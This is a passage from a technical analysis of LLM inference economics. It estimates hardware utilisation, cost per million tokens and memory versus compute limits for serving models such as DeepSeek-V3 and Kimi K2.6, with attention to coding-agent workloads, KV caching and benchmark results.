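Yuan and Long give a figure of 20 to 25 percent utilisation for large clusters, but DeepSeek's post gives throughput rather than utilisation. Applying Yuan and Long's formula to the post's 14,800 tokens per second gives 14 percent of the server's peak for 16-bit arithmetic. Their figure fits a later reproduction better. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that the serving program SGLang reached 22,282 tokens per second per server on H100s, or 21 percent of the 16-bit peak. But both systems use 8-bit arithmetic to multiply by most of the weights, and the chips' 8-bit peak is twice as high. Against that peak, the figures are 7 and 10 percent.

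The formula also leaves out attention, which matters a lot for this model. DeepSeek compresses the KV cache by storing a short list of numbers per token instead of full keys and values. This saves memory but makes attention in decode take about four times as much arithmetic, as Erdil explains. Erdil's formula for the extra operations per token is

attention FLOP = 4 × layers × heads × numbers per head × tokens in the conversation

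DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers and 128 heads, and the compressed list has 512 numbers. At the average conversation length of 4,989 tokens, attention takes about 80 billion operations per new token, slightly more than the 74 billion for the weights. DeepSeek computes attention in 16-bit arithmetic, so at peak speed it takes another 15 percent of the available time, bringing the total to about 22 percent. Yuan and Long's range is thus about right for DeepSeek's production system, though this calculation reaches it differently.

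This is far better than the 0.6 percent they calculate for a single server, even allowing for attention. Whether arithmetic or bandwidth is the limit also depends heavily on the type of attention. Erdil estimates that models with DeepSeek's kind of compression often become limited by attention arithmetic at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens. Models with ordinary grouped attention, such as the Llama series, stay limited by bandwidth at long contexts whatever the batch size.

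DeepSeek's servers handled 608 billion input tokens and 168 billion output tokens that day. Dividing by the average rates per server gives about 95 servers for prefill and 131 for decode, a total close to the reported average of 227. So about two-fifths of the servers were doing prefill, even though 56 percent of the input tokens were already cached and needed no new prefill. Prefill is normally compute-bound, so doubling the memory bandwidth of every chip would have made those servers little faster.

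Even the prefill servers ran well below their peak. Each processed about 32,000 new tokens per second, and the weight arithmetic for that uses 15 percent of the 8-bit peak. LMSYS notes that DeepSeek's prefill software ran about twice as fast in DeepSeek's own benchmark as in its production service. Part of the loss in any such system comes from uneven demand for experts, since the whole group of chips has to wait for the busiest one. In the SGLang developers' tests, rearranging and duplicating experts to balance the load made prefill 1.5 times as fast and decode 2.5 times as fast.

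### From $21 to $0.26 per million tokens

Yuan and Long estimate that the cost of a million output tokens from DeepSeek-R1 falls from about $21 on a single server to $0.26 on a 96-chip cluster. They divide the hourly cost of the hardware by the tokens it produces in an hour. An eight-chip H100 server costs $350,000, which comes to $21 per hour when spread over two years and combined with the cost of electricity. The table applies this hourly price to the throughput of several systems running DeepSeek-V3 or R1, which have the same architecture.

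| System | Tokens per second, each user | Output tokens per second, each server | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server, 16 users | 17 | 270 | $21 |
| One server, 100 users | 6 | 620 | $9.41 |
| Two servers as one unit, SGLang | about 8 | 4,300 | $1.36 |
| DeepSeek's production decode, 18 servers per unit | 20–22 | 14,800 | $0.39 |
| SGLang's decode test, 9 servers as one unit | 11 | 22,300 | $0.26 |

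Scale explains only part of this eightyfold fall. The single-server figures come from one developer's tests with other software. The SGLang developers compared two setups on the same 96 chips, first splitting the model across pairs of servers and then using expert parallelism and separate machines. Decode became 5.2 times faster, largely because each chip stored fewer weights, which left room for a batch four times the size. The remaining gap, a factor of about 16 between the single server and the pair, must come mostly from larger batches and better software. An operator with 16 chips and about a thousand simultaneous users could therefore get most of the savings without a large cluster.

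The $0.26 also covers decode only. The developers tested decode on 72 chips and assumed that other machines would supply finished prefill at no cost. Their prefill servers handled about 52,300 tokens per second, which adds $0.11 per million input tokens at the same hourly price. With DeepSeek's mix of about 1.6 new input tokens per output token, the total would be about $0.44. DeepSeek's own figures lead to a similar result. It put the daily cost of its fleet at $87,072, assuming a rent of $2 per chip per hour, or about $0.52 per million output tokens with prefill included. (LMSYS gives $0.20 for its own system, which is lower than $0.26 only because it assumes cheaper hardware.)

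The cheapest system would also be slow for users, who would wait 2 to 5 seconds for an answer to begin and then receive about ten tokens per second. The tests used prompts of only about 2,000 tokens. DeepSeek's production service was twice as fast and handled longer conversations, so it is the more convincing example. The throughput itself doesn't seem to be a fluke, since vLLM's developers report 2,200 tokens per second per chip for the same family of models on H200s.

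### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding also uses arithmetic capacity that decode leaves idle. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, much as it would process a prompt. The chip reads the KV cache once for several tokens instead of once for each, a reduction that larger batches don't provide, so it does more arithmetic for each byte it reads.

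The large model accepts each drafted token with a probability that depends on how likely both models considered it. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement. Erdil notes that the resulting text follows exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone. If the draft has γ tokens and each is accepted with probability α, the average number of tokens gained per pass is

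(1 − α^γ) ÷ (1 − α)

With four drafted tokens and an acceptance rate of 80 percent, this is about three.

Erdil's model predicts that speculative decoding makes Llama 3 70B 66 percent faster and Llama 3.1 405B twice as fast at the same cost per token. Epoch AI assumes that speculative decoding triples decode throughput but multiplies total throughput by only 1.6 to 2, because it does not speed up prefill. Patel and colleagues measured a larger effect with multi-token prediction, in which extra parts of the large model produce the draft. In one of their tests, the cost of DeepSeek-R1 fell from $0.251 to $0.057 per million tokens, counting input and output together.

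These gains shrink as batches grow, because larger batches leave less arithmetic idle. In mixture-of-experts models, the drafted tokens may also need different experts, which makes the chip read more weights. Still, Epoch AI thinks most major providers probably use speculative decoding. If so, their decode chips must have arithmetic to spare even with many users, because speculative decoding would not raise throughput on a compute-bound chip.

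### Epoch AI's model of a 72-chip rack

Epoch AI's model of Kimi K2.6, the source of the first section's example, combines these methods. In it, B users share a rack of 72 GB200 chips, and each sends 8,000 input tokens and receives 1,000 output tokens. Prefill takes B milliseconds of arithmetic and about 1 millisecond of data movement. Decode takes 868 milliseconds to read the weights, plus 0.5B milliseconds to read the caches. Without speculative decoding, the arithmetic in decode takes less time than these reads at any batch size, so decode on its own is always bandwidth-bound.

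With chunked prefill, the rack can do the arithmetic for one group of prompts while it reads data for another group's decode. The time for a full cycle is then whichever total is longer:

cycle time = the greater of (1B + aB) and (869 + 0.5B) milliseconds

Here a is the decode arithmetic per user. Epoch AI's article gives it as 0.3 in one place and 0.5 in another. With 0.5, the two totals are equal at about 870 users, the crossover Epoch AI reports. With 0.3, they are equal at about 1,090. A direct count of the operations, using 32 billion weights per token and the Kimi K2 family's 64 attention heads and 61 layers, gives about 0.28, so the crossover is probably closer to 1,090 users. Beyond the crossover, the rack is compute-bound.

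Longer prompts lower the crossover, because the arithmetic for attention in prefill grows with the square of the prompt's length. At 25,000 input tokens, Epoch AI puts the crossover at 130 users. This estimate assumes that the rack has to process every prompt from the start.

These numbers describe a rack running at its full rated speed. Epoch AI's fit to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same core architecture, gave the efficiencies of 65 percent for arithmetic and 30 percent for bandwidth, and a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step. That delay alone limits each user to 200 tokens per second without speculative decoding. In the full estimate, which includes speculative decoding, the corrections reduced the rack's predicted output from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second.

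Since bandwidth suffers more than arithmetic, the corrections also move the crossover:

| Decode arithmetic per user | Crossover at rated speed | Crossover with fitted efficiencies | Tokens per second, each user, at the fitted crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ms | 870 users | 4,500 users | 65 |
| 0.3 ms | 1,090 users | 8,700 users | 45 |

Even the largest of these batches would fit in memory, because a conversation of this length needs about 0.3 gigabytes of cache and the rack has room for roughly 40,000 such conversations. The speeds are also above the 35 tokens per second that Epoch AI takes as the minimum for a usable service. An operator with enough users could therefore reach the point where arithmetic is the limit, but it would need at least five times as many users as the headline figure implies.

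This is a rough estimate. Epoch AI says that its model, before the corrections, overestimated throughput in the benchmark runs by a factor of five on average. The error was smaller at high throughput, but the largest runs used far fewer chips than a full rack, so the predicted crossover lies outside the range of the data. So do Epoch AI's estimates of world token supply, which use the same model. The result also depends on the amount of prefill. If 56 percent of the input tokens were already cached, as in DeepSeek's traffic, the arithmetic would take less time than the data movement at the fitted efficiencies, however many users the rack had.

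### Speed, cost and network latency

The limits change again when an operator sells speed. It can shorten each step by spreading the model over more chips, so that each has less to read and compute. But the chips have to exchange results several times in every layer, and each exchange takes time no matter how little data it involves. Erdil's model of a decode step is

time per token = (layers × exchanges per layer × time per exchange) + the greater of (memory time) and (arithmetic time)

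Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each with four exchanges between chips. NVIDIA's communication software takes at least 6.8 microseconds per exchange, so the exchanges add more than 2 milliseconds per token. Adding chips shortens the memory and arithmetic times but makes each exchange slower. Erdil estimates that this model, with 8-bit weights, runs fastest on 24 H100s.

At that point, extra bandwidth helps little. In the simple version of the model, the shortest possible time per token falls with the cube root of bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth saves only about 20 percent. Erdil compares this with Groq's chips, which have about 24 times the bandwidth of an H100. The cube root of 24 is 2.9, and services running on Groq were two to three times as fast as the fastest ones on NVIDIA chips. For short conversations at top speed, then, the main limit is network latency rather than memory or arithmetic.

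Erdil also argues that memory capacity rarely limits an efficient service on NVIDIA hardware. An H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory, so if users expect more than about 41 tokens per second, it can't read everything it holds within one step, and more capacity wouldn't help. Measurements don't fully support this, because even at 58 and 78 tokens per second per user, the H200's lead over the H100 on Llama 3.3 70B was too large for bandwidth alone to explain.

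Faster generation also costs more per token, because faster steps require smaller batches. In Erdil's model, an efficient setup for DeepSeek-V3 uses 54 H100s to serve 247 conversations at 116 tokens per second each, at a cost of $1.10 per million tokens. At the same hourly price of $2 per chip, LMSYS's cluster serves each user about 11 tokens per second for $0.20 per million. A tenfold increase in speed thus raises the cost about fivefold. At the speeds providers typically offer, Erdil expects utilisation in decode to be three to five times lower than in prefill.

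Patel and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared 72-chip GB200 racks with ordinary eight-chip B200 servers. At 60 tokens per second per user, each chip in the rack produced nearly three times as many tokens as a chip in the server. At 130 tokens per second, the advantage had almost disappeared, because the batches had become so small that the work fitted on a single server and the rack's fast links between chips no longer mattered.

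### Who has enough users

Most of these methods need many simultaneous users, and some reduce throughput when there are too few. When the SGLang developers split each batch in two to hide communication, throughput rose by 25.5 percent with 256 conversations per chip but fell by 27 percent with 32. *DynaFlow* (2026), a follow-up to NanoFlow, reports maximum gains over vLLM of 17 to 29 percent for three models on busy systems. On light workloads, the same technique cut throughput to as little as 35 percent of what it had been.

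By a rough calculation, a large cluster needs millions of customers to stay busy. At DeepSeek's speed, the system spends about eight minutes a day writing for someone who reads ten answers of 1,000 tokens each. Keeping 12,700 conversations going at once on one 144-chip group would then take about 2.3 million such people, if their use were spread evenly over the day. DeepSeek had enough traffic for several groups, with more than 90,000 conversations in progress on average.

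Usage is never that even. DeepSeek's fleet peaked at 278 servers, and at night the company moved some of them to research and training. An operator without other work for its chips would have to pay for them while they sat idle. Operators also need enough users for each model they offer, because conversations with different models can't share a reading of the weights. A company that serves many older or customised models may run small batches for most of them, even if it has plenty of customers overall.

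The largest AI companies can meet these conditions for their main products. Patel and colleagues say the same is true of specialised providers such as TogetherAI, Baseten and Fireworks, which pool the demand of many smaller customers. Software is less of a barrier than it used to be. SemiAnalysis describes thousands of hours of engineering work on serving DeepSeek V4, most of which is now in the open-source versions of SGLang and vLLM. Hardware is a bigger obstacle for smaller operators. Yuan and Long put the price of a suitable cluster at $4 million to $13 million.

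They expect companies that run models on their own premises, national clouds and telecom operators to lack the necessary traffic. A hospital that sends its requests to a large provider has them batched with other customers' requests, but one that has to keep patient data on its own machines can fill its batches only with requests from its own staff. Even with good software and about a thousand simultaneous users, the pair of servers in the SGLang test used only about 4 percent of their peak 16-bit arithmetic for the weights, and few hospitals would have that many people waiting for an answer at once.

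## What agents demand from memory

The crossover between memory and arithmetic depends on how much prefill comes with each answer, and agents have an unusual ratio of prefill to generated text. An agent works through a task in many turns. In each turn, the model writes a short text, often a command for a tool that searches files or runs tests. Software then runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.

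This kind of traffic can support either the view that memory is the limit or the view that compute is, since a long context strains memory but also requires a lot of prefill computation. Which effect is larger depends mainly on how much of each input the operator has kept from earlier turns.

### One session, turn by turn

When a turn ends, the server can keep the conversation's KV cache, so that it runs prefill only on the new tokens when the conversation returns with a tool result. The prefix cache hit rate is the share of input tokens already in the cache. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology* gives the example of a session with 20 requests. In the last request, the server finds 234,900 input tokens in the cache, runs prefill on 1,600 and generates 390 output tokens. The hit rate is 99.3 percent for that request but 92.6 percent for the whole session, because the server had to process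 each part of the conversation when it first arrived.

Some sessions also start sub-agents, which are separate conversations that each handle part of the task and report back. Some sub-agents copy the main agent's context, while others start fresh and need a full prefill. They tend to arrive in bursts, and if memory is short, their caches can push out the main agent's cache, which the server will need again as soon as they finish.

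While a tool runs, the agent's cache takes up memory but the chip does not read it, so waiting agents need capacity more than bandwidth. In SemiAnalysis' recordings of coding agents, the median pause between turns was 3.84 seconds, and about a tenth of the pauses lasted more than a minute. The median answer was 444 tokens, which takes about 7.7 seconds to write at 58 tokens per second. At that speed, a typical cache sits unread for about a third of the time, and at 200 tokens per second it would sit unread for almost two-thirds. Faster chips therefore increase the share of memory that waiting agents occupy.

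### 393 recorded coding sessions

The recordings come from *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a benchmark released in August 2026. SemiAnalysis routed its staff's coding agents through a program that logged every request and response. It collected more than 8,000 sessions with 610 billion tokens, which cost over $3 million, and published 393 of those sessions, all from Anthropic's Claude Code.

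SemiAnalysis removed the original text from the published sessions by cutting each request into blocks of 64 tokens and replacing each block with an identifier that depends on everything before it. Requests that begin the same way therefore begin with the same identifiers, so a replay preserves which parts of a request the server has already processed. The replay program fills the blocks with synthetic code, keeps a fixed number of sessions running and reproduces the recorded pauses. It starts each session between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through, so that the server already holds some context, and measures for an hour.

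The sample covers only one research firm's staff using one tool, Claude Code, which adds more context of its own than leaner tools do. It also leaves out sessions with fewer than 20 requests, so it favours long contexts. However, operators might reach a higher cache hit rate than the replay program does. The program gives every session a unique opening so that sessions can't share caches, while real Claude Code users often send identical instructions at the start.

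The sessions have a median of 43 turns, with 142,000 input tokens per request and a possible cache hit rate above 96 percent (vLLM, 2026). About 44 percent of them use sub-agents. When SemiAnalysis replayed the sessions on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the medians were lower, at 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens. Ten percent of the requests had more than 272,000 input tokens, and 1 percent had more than 675,000.

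These medians understate the load, because a few very long requests account for much of it. The percentiles that Quilici and colleagues report fit a log-normal distribution closely, and the fitted averages are about 130,000 input tokens and 970 output tokens, or about 134 input tokens per output token. Even if the server has stored 96 percent of those input tokens, about five are new. Agents can therefore need a lot of prefill even with a very high hit rate. DeepSeek's service in early 2025 had a hit rate of 56 percent but needed 1.6 new input tokens per output token.

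### Kimi K2.6 with a stored context

Epoch AI's model of Kimi K2.6 running on a rack of 72 GB200 chips can show which limit agents reach first. In the original model, the rack has to process every prompt from the start. The version below uses 128,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, close to the averages above, and varies the share of the input already in the cache.

Epoch AI uses 4-bit arithmetic for the weights, at 720 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the rack, and 8-bit arithmetic for attention, which runs at half that rate. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion weights per token, so

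weight arithmetic in prefill = 2 × 32 billion × new tokens ÷ (720 × 10¹⁵)

The model has 64 attention heads in each of 61 layers, and each head works with 192 numbers per key and 128 per value, or 320 in total. That gives

attention arithmetic in prefill = 2 × 320 × 64 × 61 × new tokens × average context ÷ (360 × 10¹⁵)

The average context is the mean number of tokens that a new token attends to. With nothing cached, it is 64,000, because the first token attends to almost nothing and the last to the whole prompt. With 95 percent cached, the 6,400 new tokens all come at the end of the prompt, and the average rises to 124,800. Caching therefore cuts the number of new tokens by a factor of twenty but the attention time by only about a factor of ten.

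Decode is the same in every case. Writing 1,000 tokens takes 0.09 milliseconds of arithmetic for the weights and 2.85 milliseconds for attention, by Erdil's formula for compressed caches. The cache takes about 35 kilobytes per token, or 4.5 gigabytes for the conversation. The rack reads the whole cache once for each token it writes, and at 576 terabytes per second the 1,000 reads take 7.8 milliseconds.

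| Input already cached | New tokens | Prefill, weights | Prefill, attention | Decode arithmetic | All arithmetic | Cache reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 128,000 | 11.4 ms | 56.9 ms | 2.9 ms | 71 ms | 7.8 ms |
| 95% | 6,400 | 0.6 ms | 5.5 ms | 2.9 ms | 9.1 ms | 7.8 ms |
| 99% | 1,280 | 0.1 ms | 1.1 ms | 2.9 ms | 4.2 ms | 7.8 ms |

These times are per user. The rack also spends 868 milliseconds reading the weights 1,000 times, which all users share. Arithmetic becomes the limit at 14 users with nothing cached and at about 700 with 95 percent cached, but never with 99 percent cached. If the rack reaches only the 65 percent of peak arithmetic and 30 percent of peak bandwidth that Epoch AI found in benchmark runs, arithmetic becomes the limit at 35 users with nothing cached, and bandwidth is the limit at both 95 and 99 percent for any number of users.

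In Epoch AI's model, longer prompts make the rack compute-bound sooner, yet the article describes long-context work such as software engineering as "more deeply memory-bound". These claims don't contradict each other, because the first holds for a long prompt that arrives for the first time and the second for a turn whose context is almost entirely in the cache.

Epoch AI estimates that world supply for requests of this length is 500 million output tokens per second, which appears to assume that nothing is cached. With 71 milliseconds of arithmetic at 65 percent efficiency, a rack can generate about 9,100 tokens per second, so the 48,000 racks that Epoch AI counts could generate about 440 million. Coding agents with high cache hit rates would get several times as many tokens from the same racks.

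At full rated speed, though, Kimi K2.6 spends longer on cache reading than on arithmetic only if more than about 96 percent of the input is cached. With the fitted efficiencies, the threshold is 88 percent. Speculative decoding increases arithmetic's share of the time. If it cuts the number of steps to a third, cache reading falls to 2.6 milliseconds per user, while the arithmetic stays the same or grows slightly. With 95 percent of the input cached and the fitted efficiencies, the rack would then be compute-bound at about 185 users or more.

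The answer is much clearer for models without a compressed cache. Llama 3 70B stores 42.9 gigabytes for a conversation of this length. Reading that 1,000 times takes about 13 seconds at the full bandwidth of one H100, while the arithmetic takes about 3 seconds with 95 percent of the input cached. Reading the cache would still take longer with a third as many steps.

Agents can safely be called memory-bound on models with ordinary attention, but on a model like Kimi K2.6 it depends on the cache hit rate, the software and the memory capacity. A server without enough room for its agents' caches has to process some of their input again, and each percentage point of the input that it reprocesses adds about 1.2 milliseconds of arithmetic per user. Its operator would see the arithmetic units become busier, and might conclude that it needed more of them rather than more memory.

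### Half as much memory again, twice the cache

NVIDIA's B300 has 50 percent more HBM than the B200 and the same bandwidth, so comparing the two on AgentX shows the effect of extra capacity. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* reports results for both chips running that model with vLLM, with 3 terabytes of ordinary server memory for caches that did not fit in HBM.

| | B300 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
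| Sessions running at once | 384 | 196 |
| Tokens the HBM cache could hold | 43 million | 22 million |
| Hit rate in HBM | 91% | 73% |
| Further hits in ordinary memory | 1.4% | nearly 20% |

An eight-chip B300 server has about 50% more memory than an eight-chip B200 server but about twice as much room for conversation caches, because the model's weights take up the same space on both. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion weights need about 800 gigabytes at 4 bits. The B200 server has about 1,500 gigabytes of HBM, which leaves 700 for caches. The B300 server has about 2,250, which leaves 1,450. The larger the model is compared with the server, the greater the percentage increase in cache space from any extra memory.

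The difference in hit rates is harder to explain, because both servers had room for about 112,000 tokens per session. The B300 had more memory but was serving almost twice as many sessions. One possible reason is that larger pools cope better with uneven demand. In this setup, each chip keeps the caches of its own sessions, and a B200 has room for about 2.75 million tokens while a B300 has room for 5.4 million. A single session of 675,000 tokens takes up a quarter of the B200's room but only an eighth of the B300's. A burst of sub-agents would also take up a larger share of the B200's room.

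Both servers found about 92 or 93 percent of their input tokens in cache when hits in ordinary memory are included. The B200 server recomputed little more than the B300 server but fetched far more from this slower memory. If it had recomputed the tokens it fetched from there, its hit rate would have been 73 percent. For Kimi K2.6 in the example above, a fall from 93 to 73 percent would increase the time spent on arithmetic from 11 to 33 milliseconds per user.

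SemiAnalysis also finds that the two chips deliver similar performance per dollar on this model, so the extra memory was worth roughly what it cost. Memory is not the only difference, though, since the rack version of the newer chip can also do 50 percent more 4-bit arithmetic per second, by Epoch AI's figures. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* reports up to 2.83 times the throughput on the newer rack with ordinary single-turn requests. That is more than a proportional gain from the 50 percent increase in either memory or arithmetic. Part of it may come from larger batches, which the extra memory makes room for.

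### Moving caches to ordinary memory

Offloading means copying KV caches from HBM to the server's ordinary memory (DRAM) or to disks. It works well for agents because most of their pauses are long enough to move a cache out and back. Quilici and colleagues cite a test with AMD's serving software in which reloading a 32,000-token context from DRAM took 0.32 seconds, while recomputing it took about 2.5 seconds. When vLLM's developers extended offloading to DeepSeek V4, output throughput was 82 percent higher than with recomputing, and the average request took 47 percent less time.

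Servers that store caches in DRAM usually copy each one there as soon as it enters HBM, so that they can delete the HBM copy at any time. The DRAM then holds a duplicate of every cache in HBM, and only the space beyond that adds capacity. SemiAnalysis advises having 1.5 to 3 times as much DRAM for caches as HBM.

Reloading a cache also takes up HBM before the cache can be used, because the server has to reserve room for it while other conversations are still running. In one test of LMCache, an open-source caching program, requests with more than 100,000 tokens of context each reserved space for their whole cache before loading any of it. With 32 sessions running, these reservations filled the memory while all the requests were waiting for more, and the run stopped after 28 requests. After developers changed the program to reserve space piece by piece, the same test completed 120 requests.

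The main limitation of offloading is that it helps only with conversations that are waiting. During decode, a model with ordinary attention reads the cache for every earlier token, so the whole cache has to be in HBM. vLLM's *GLM 5.3 Optimizations, Part 1* (2026) makes this point and concludes that GPU memory still limits how many requests can run at once. *ESS* (2025), a paper from Baidu, describes the same limit for a DeepSeek model from late 2025, where the growing cache kept batches small and limited decode throughput. Both propose ways to keep part of an active conversation's cache outside HBM, which are possible only because these models read the cache for only some earlier tokens.

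The H200 could serve DeepSeek V4 Pro to a few agents at a competitive cost, but with more agents it was so short of HBM and relied so heavily on offloading to DRAM that SemiAnalysis calls the resulting delays unreasonable. An eight-chip H200 server has 1,128 gigabytes of HBM, so 800 gigabytes of weights would leave less than half as much room for caches as on a B200 server.

### What software changed without new hardware

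Agents also expose weaknesses in serving software, and fixing some of these raised throughput by more than any of the memory upgrades on AgentX. The largest reported gain, a 141 percent rise in output throughput with DeepSeek V4 Pro, came from a scheduling change in SGLang. Chips that share a mixture-of-experts model have to move through each step together, so one chip with a long queue of prefill could keep the others from decoding. The change made SGLang run some decode steps between prefills.

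This is good evidence that the hardware had been idle, but the system was too overloaded to be a realistic service. The median wait for the first token was already 36.5 seconds before the change and rose to 59 seconds afterwards. Quilici and colleagues consider 5 to 10 seconds the longest acceptable wait for an interactive service, even for the slowest tenth of requests.

The evidence for a similar change in vLLM is more convincing. By default, one long prompt could take up all the prefill capacity while short turns waited behind it. When the developers limited each request to 512 prefill tokens per step, total tokens processed per chip rose by up to 93 percent, and generation became about 2.3 times faster by their measure for the slowest requests. However, long prompts had to wait longer.

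Other fixes concerned the cache itself. AMD's serving software, ATOM, had a cache hit rate of 5.6 percent on a replay with 48 sessions. Some layers in DeepSeek V4 attend only to recent tokens, and ATOM had been deleting the small amount of data these layers needed to resume. It therefore rejected nine out of ten matches it found in the cache. After its developers fixed this, the hit rate rose to 96.45 percent with the same memory.

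Poor routing can also waste a cache. One configuration running MiniMax M3 on GB200 chips had a cache hit rate of 28.8 percent, when 96 percent was possible, because it sent returning sessions to chips that did not hold their caches. vLLM's developers found that sending each session back to the same chip gave better throughput than every method they tried for spreading the load evenly. Moving a cache to a less busy chip took up memory there, so that chip could admit fewer sessions.

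These results show that an operator can waste memory as easily as run short of it. They are not evidence that arithmetic is the limit, since much of the gain came from keeping caches or letting decode proceed. In vLLM's best reported run of DeepSeek V4 Pro that gave nearly every request more than 50 tokens per second, 12 GB300 chips served 256 sessions, and each chip processed 83,000 tokens per second, including cached tokens. If 4 percent of the input was new, only about 3,900 tokens per second per chip needed arithmetic for the weights, which would use less than 3 percent of the chip's peak 4-bit arithmetic rate. This estimate leaves out attention, but vLLM's developers say that attention in this model is mostly finding and fetching stored entries.

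AMD's results are another reason not to judge a chip by its memory. The MI355X has 50 percent more HBM than the B200, yet it fell behind on DeepSeek V4 Pro at high throughput. SemiAnalysis attributes this to AMD's software for spreading experts over several chips. The two chips were close at lower loads, and improvements to vLLM in late August put the B200 ahead on performance per dollar. On MiniMax M3, none of AMD's best configurations used offloading, because AMD's software copied caches between DRAM and HBM inefficiently.

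Memory capacity helped AMD's MI355X with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. At 4 bits, the weights take about 1,400 gigabytes, so one B200 server can't hold them and still have enough memory left to run the model. The B200 system therefore had to split the model across servers in a way that, until recently, ruled out speculative decoding in vLLM. The MI355X easily beat it. With AMD's own software, the MI355X also beat the GB300 rack on performance per dollar over part of the range tested.

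Kimi K3 also provides some evidence on bandwidth. vLLM's usual way of splitting the model over eight chips put a full copy of the compressed cache on every chip. When the developers divided the cache among the chips, each chip had an eighth as much of it to read. Decode became faster and the server could hold more sessions, despite the extra communication between chips. On larger systems spanning several servers, the extra communication outweighed the benefit.

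### Why one rack serves twenty times as many agents per megawatt

AgentPerf, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures agents more directly by finding how many a system can run at once before they become too slow. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes replays of coding agents fixing problems in public software projects, with up to 200 turns. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the agents had to receive at least 20, 60 or 180 tokens per second, depending on the tier, with a limit on the wait for the first token.

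The contexts are much shorter than in AgentX, averaging about 27,000 input tokens. Tools also return sooner, after a median of about one second, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*. Each agent therefore needs far less memory, and that memory sits idle for less time while tools run.

In the first results, from June 2026, NVIDIA's GB300 rack ran about 20 times as many agents per megawatt as its older H200. At a target of 30 tokens per second, NVIDIA reports 57.5 agents per chip and 61,400 per megawatt for the GB300, compared with 1.4 and 2,600 for the H200. These figures imply that each GB300 drew about 940 watts and each H200 about 540. The table compares the increase in agents with the increase in each hardware rate.

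| | GB300 | H200 | Ratio per chip | Ratio per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 57.5 | 1.4 | 41 | 24 |
| Memory capacity | 288 GB | 141 GB | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Peak arithmetic, 4-bit against 8-bit | 15,000 trillion FLOP/s | 1,979 trillion FLOP/s | 7.6 | 4.4 |

Bandwidth per watt hardly changed, so faster memory cannot explain the result. Arithmetic improved more, but still by far less than the number of agents did. The H200 cannot have run out of room for caches either. At 1.4 agents per chip, an eight-chip server runs about 11 agents, which would hold some 300,000 tokens at the average length. If each token takes as much memory as on the B200, where 22 million tokens fit in 700 gigabytes, those caches would need about 10 gigabytes, and the H200 server would have had over 300 gigabytes to spare.

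The way the chips work together explains more. If all 72 chips in a GB300 rack share one copy of the model, each read of the weights can serve up to 4,140 agents instead of 11. An H200 server can read 800 gigabytes of weights 48 times per second at its rated bandwidth, but only about 14 times at the 30 percent efficiency that Epoch AI found. With ordinary software, the server could therefore have run short of bandwidth even with few agents, although speculative decoding would help. NVIDIA credits the rack's fast links, which let many chips share the model, and software that runs communication and arithmetic at the same time. On this account, the rack's main advantage is that it needs much less bandwidth per agent.

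Some of the gap comes from software and configuration rather than hardware. NVIDIA supplied the GB300 configuration, while Artificial Analysis built the H200 configuration and says it may have more room for improvement. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* likewise attributes the poor results of NVIDIA's older chips on that model mainly to a lack of software work. The power figures cover only the chips and their HBM, not the rack's networking and cooling.

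NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* has since reported an even larger jump, with the Vera Rubin rack achieving up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300 on AgentX. These were early results that SemiAnalysis had yet to review. NVIDIA specifies 50,000 trillion FLOP/s per Rubin chip at 4 bits, only 3.3 times the GB300's rate. The 30-fold figure is the largest gap at any speed, and such gaps tend to be widest near the older system's top speed.

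Large racks do not help with every model. In AgentX, ordinary B200 and B300 servers delivered more throughput per dollar than the racks on MiniMax M3, which has about 430 billion weights. The model is small enough to run on two B300 chips, so it gains little from being spread over 72. The program that assigns conversations to chips in the racks also had to track every stored context, and it sometimes became the bottleneck when there were many long sessions.

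## Whether memory use per token can fall faster than demand rises

The calculations so far treat each model's memory use as fixed, but designers can change it. Kimi K2.6 stores about a ninth as many bytes per token as Llama 3 70B. If such savings outpace the growth in demand, a memory limit on AI services is temporary; otherwise, operators will use up the savings on larger models and longer conversations.

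### Three ways to store keys and values

Dividing the first section's formula for the KV cache by the number of tokens gives

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers of 64 attention heads, and each head works with 128 numbers. In the original design, multi-head attention, every head stores its own keys and values. With that design, a model of this shape would need 2 × 80 × 64 × 128 × 2 bytes, or 2.6 megabytes, per token at 16 bits. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) calculates that a 128,000-token conversation would take up about 336 gigabytes, more than four H100s can hold.

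Llama 3 70B uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. It has 8 sets for its 64 heads, so the cache takes 328 kilobytes per token, an eighth of what it would take if each head had its own set. All 64 heads still do their own comparisons, so the amount of arithmetic stays the same. *GQA* (2023), the paper that introduced the method, shows how developers can convert an existing model by averaging the weights that produce the keys and values of the merged heads, then training the model a little longer. Patel and Singh conclude from the literature that grouping preserves most of the original quality.

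DeepSeek's models and Kimi K2 compress the cache using a design called latent attention. For each token, all heads in a layer share one list of 576 numbers, of which 512 describe the token's content and 64 its position. Keys and values both come from this list, so the cache size is not multiplied by 2. Kimi K2 has 61 layers, so at 8 bits per number it needs 61 × 576 bytes, or 35 kilobytes, per token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives 70 kilobytes at 16 bits for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same dimensions.

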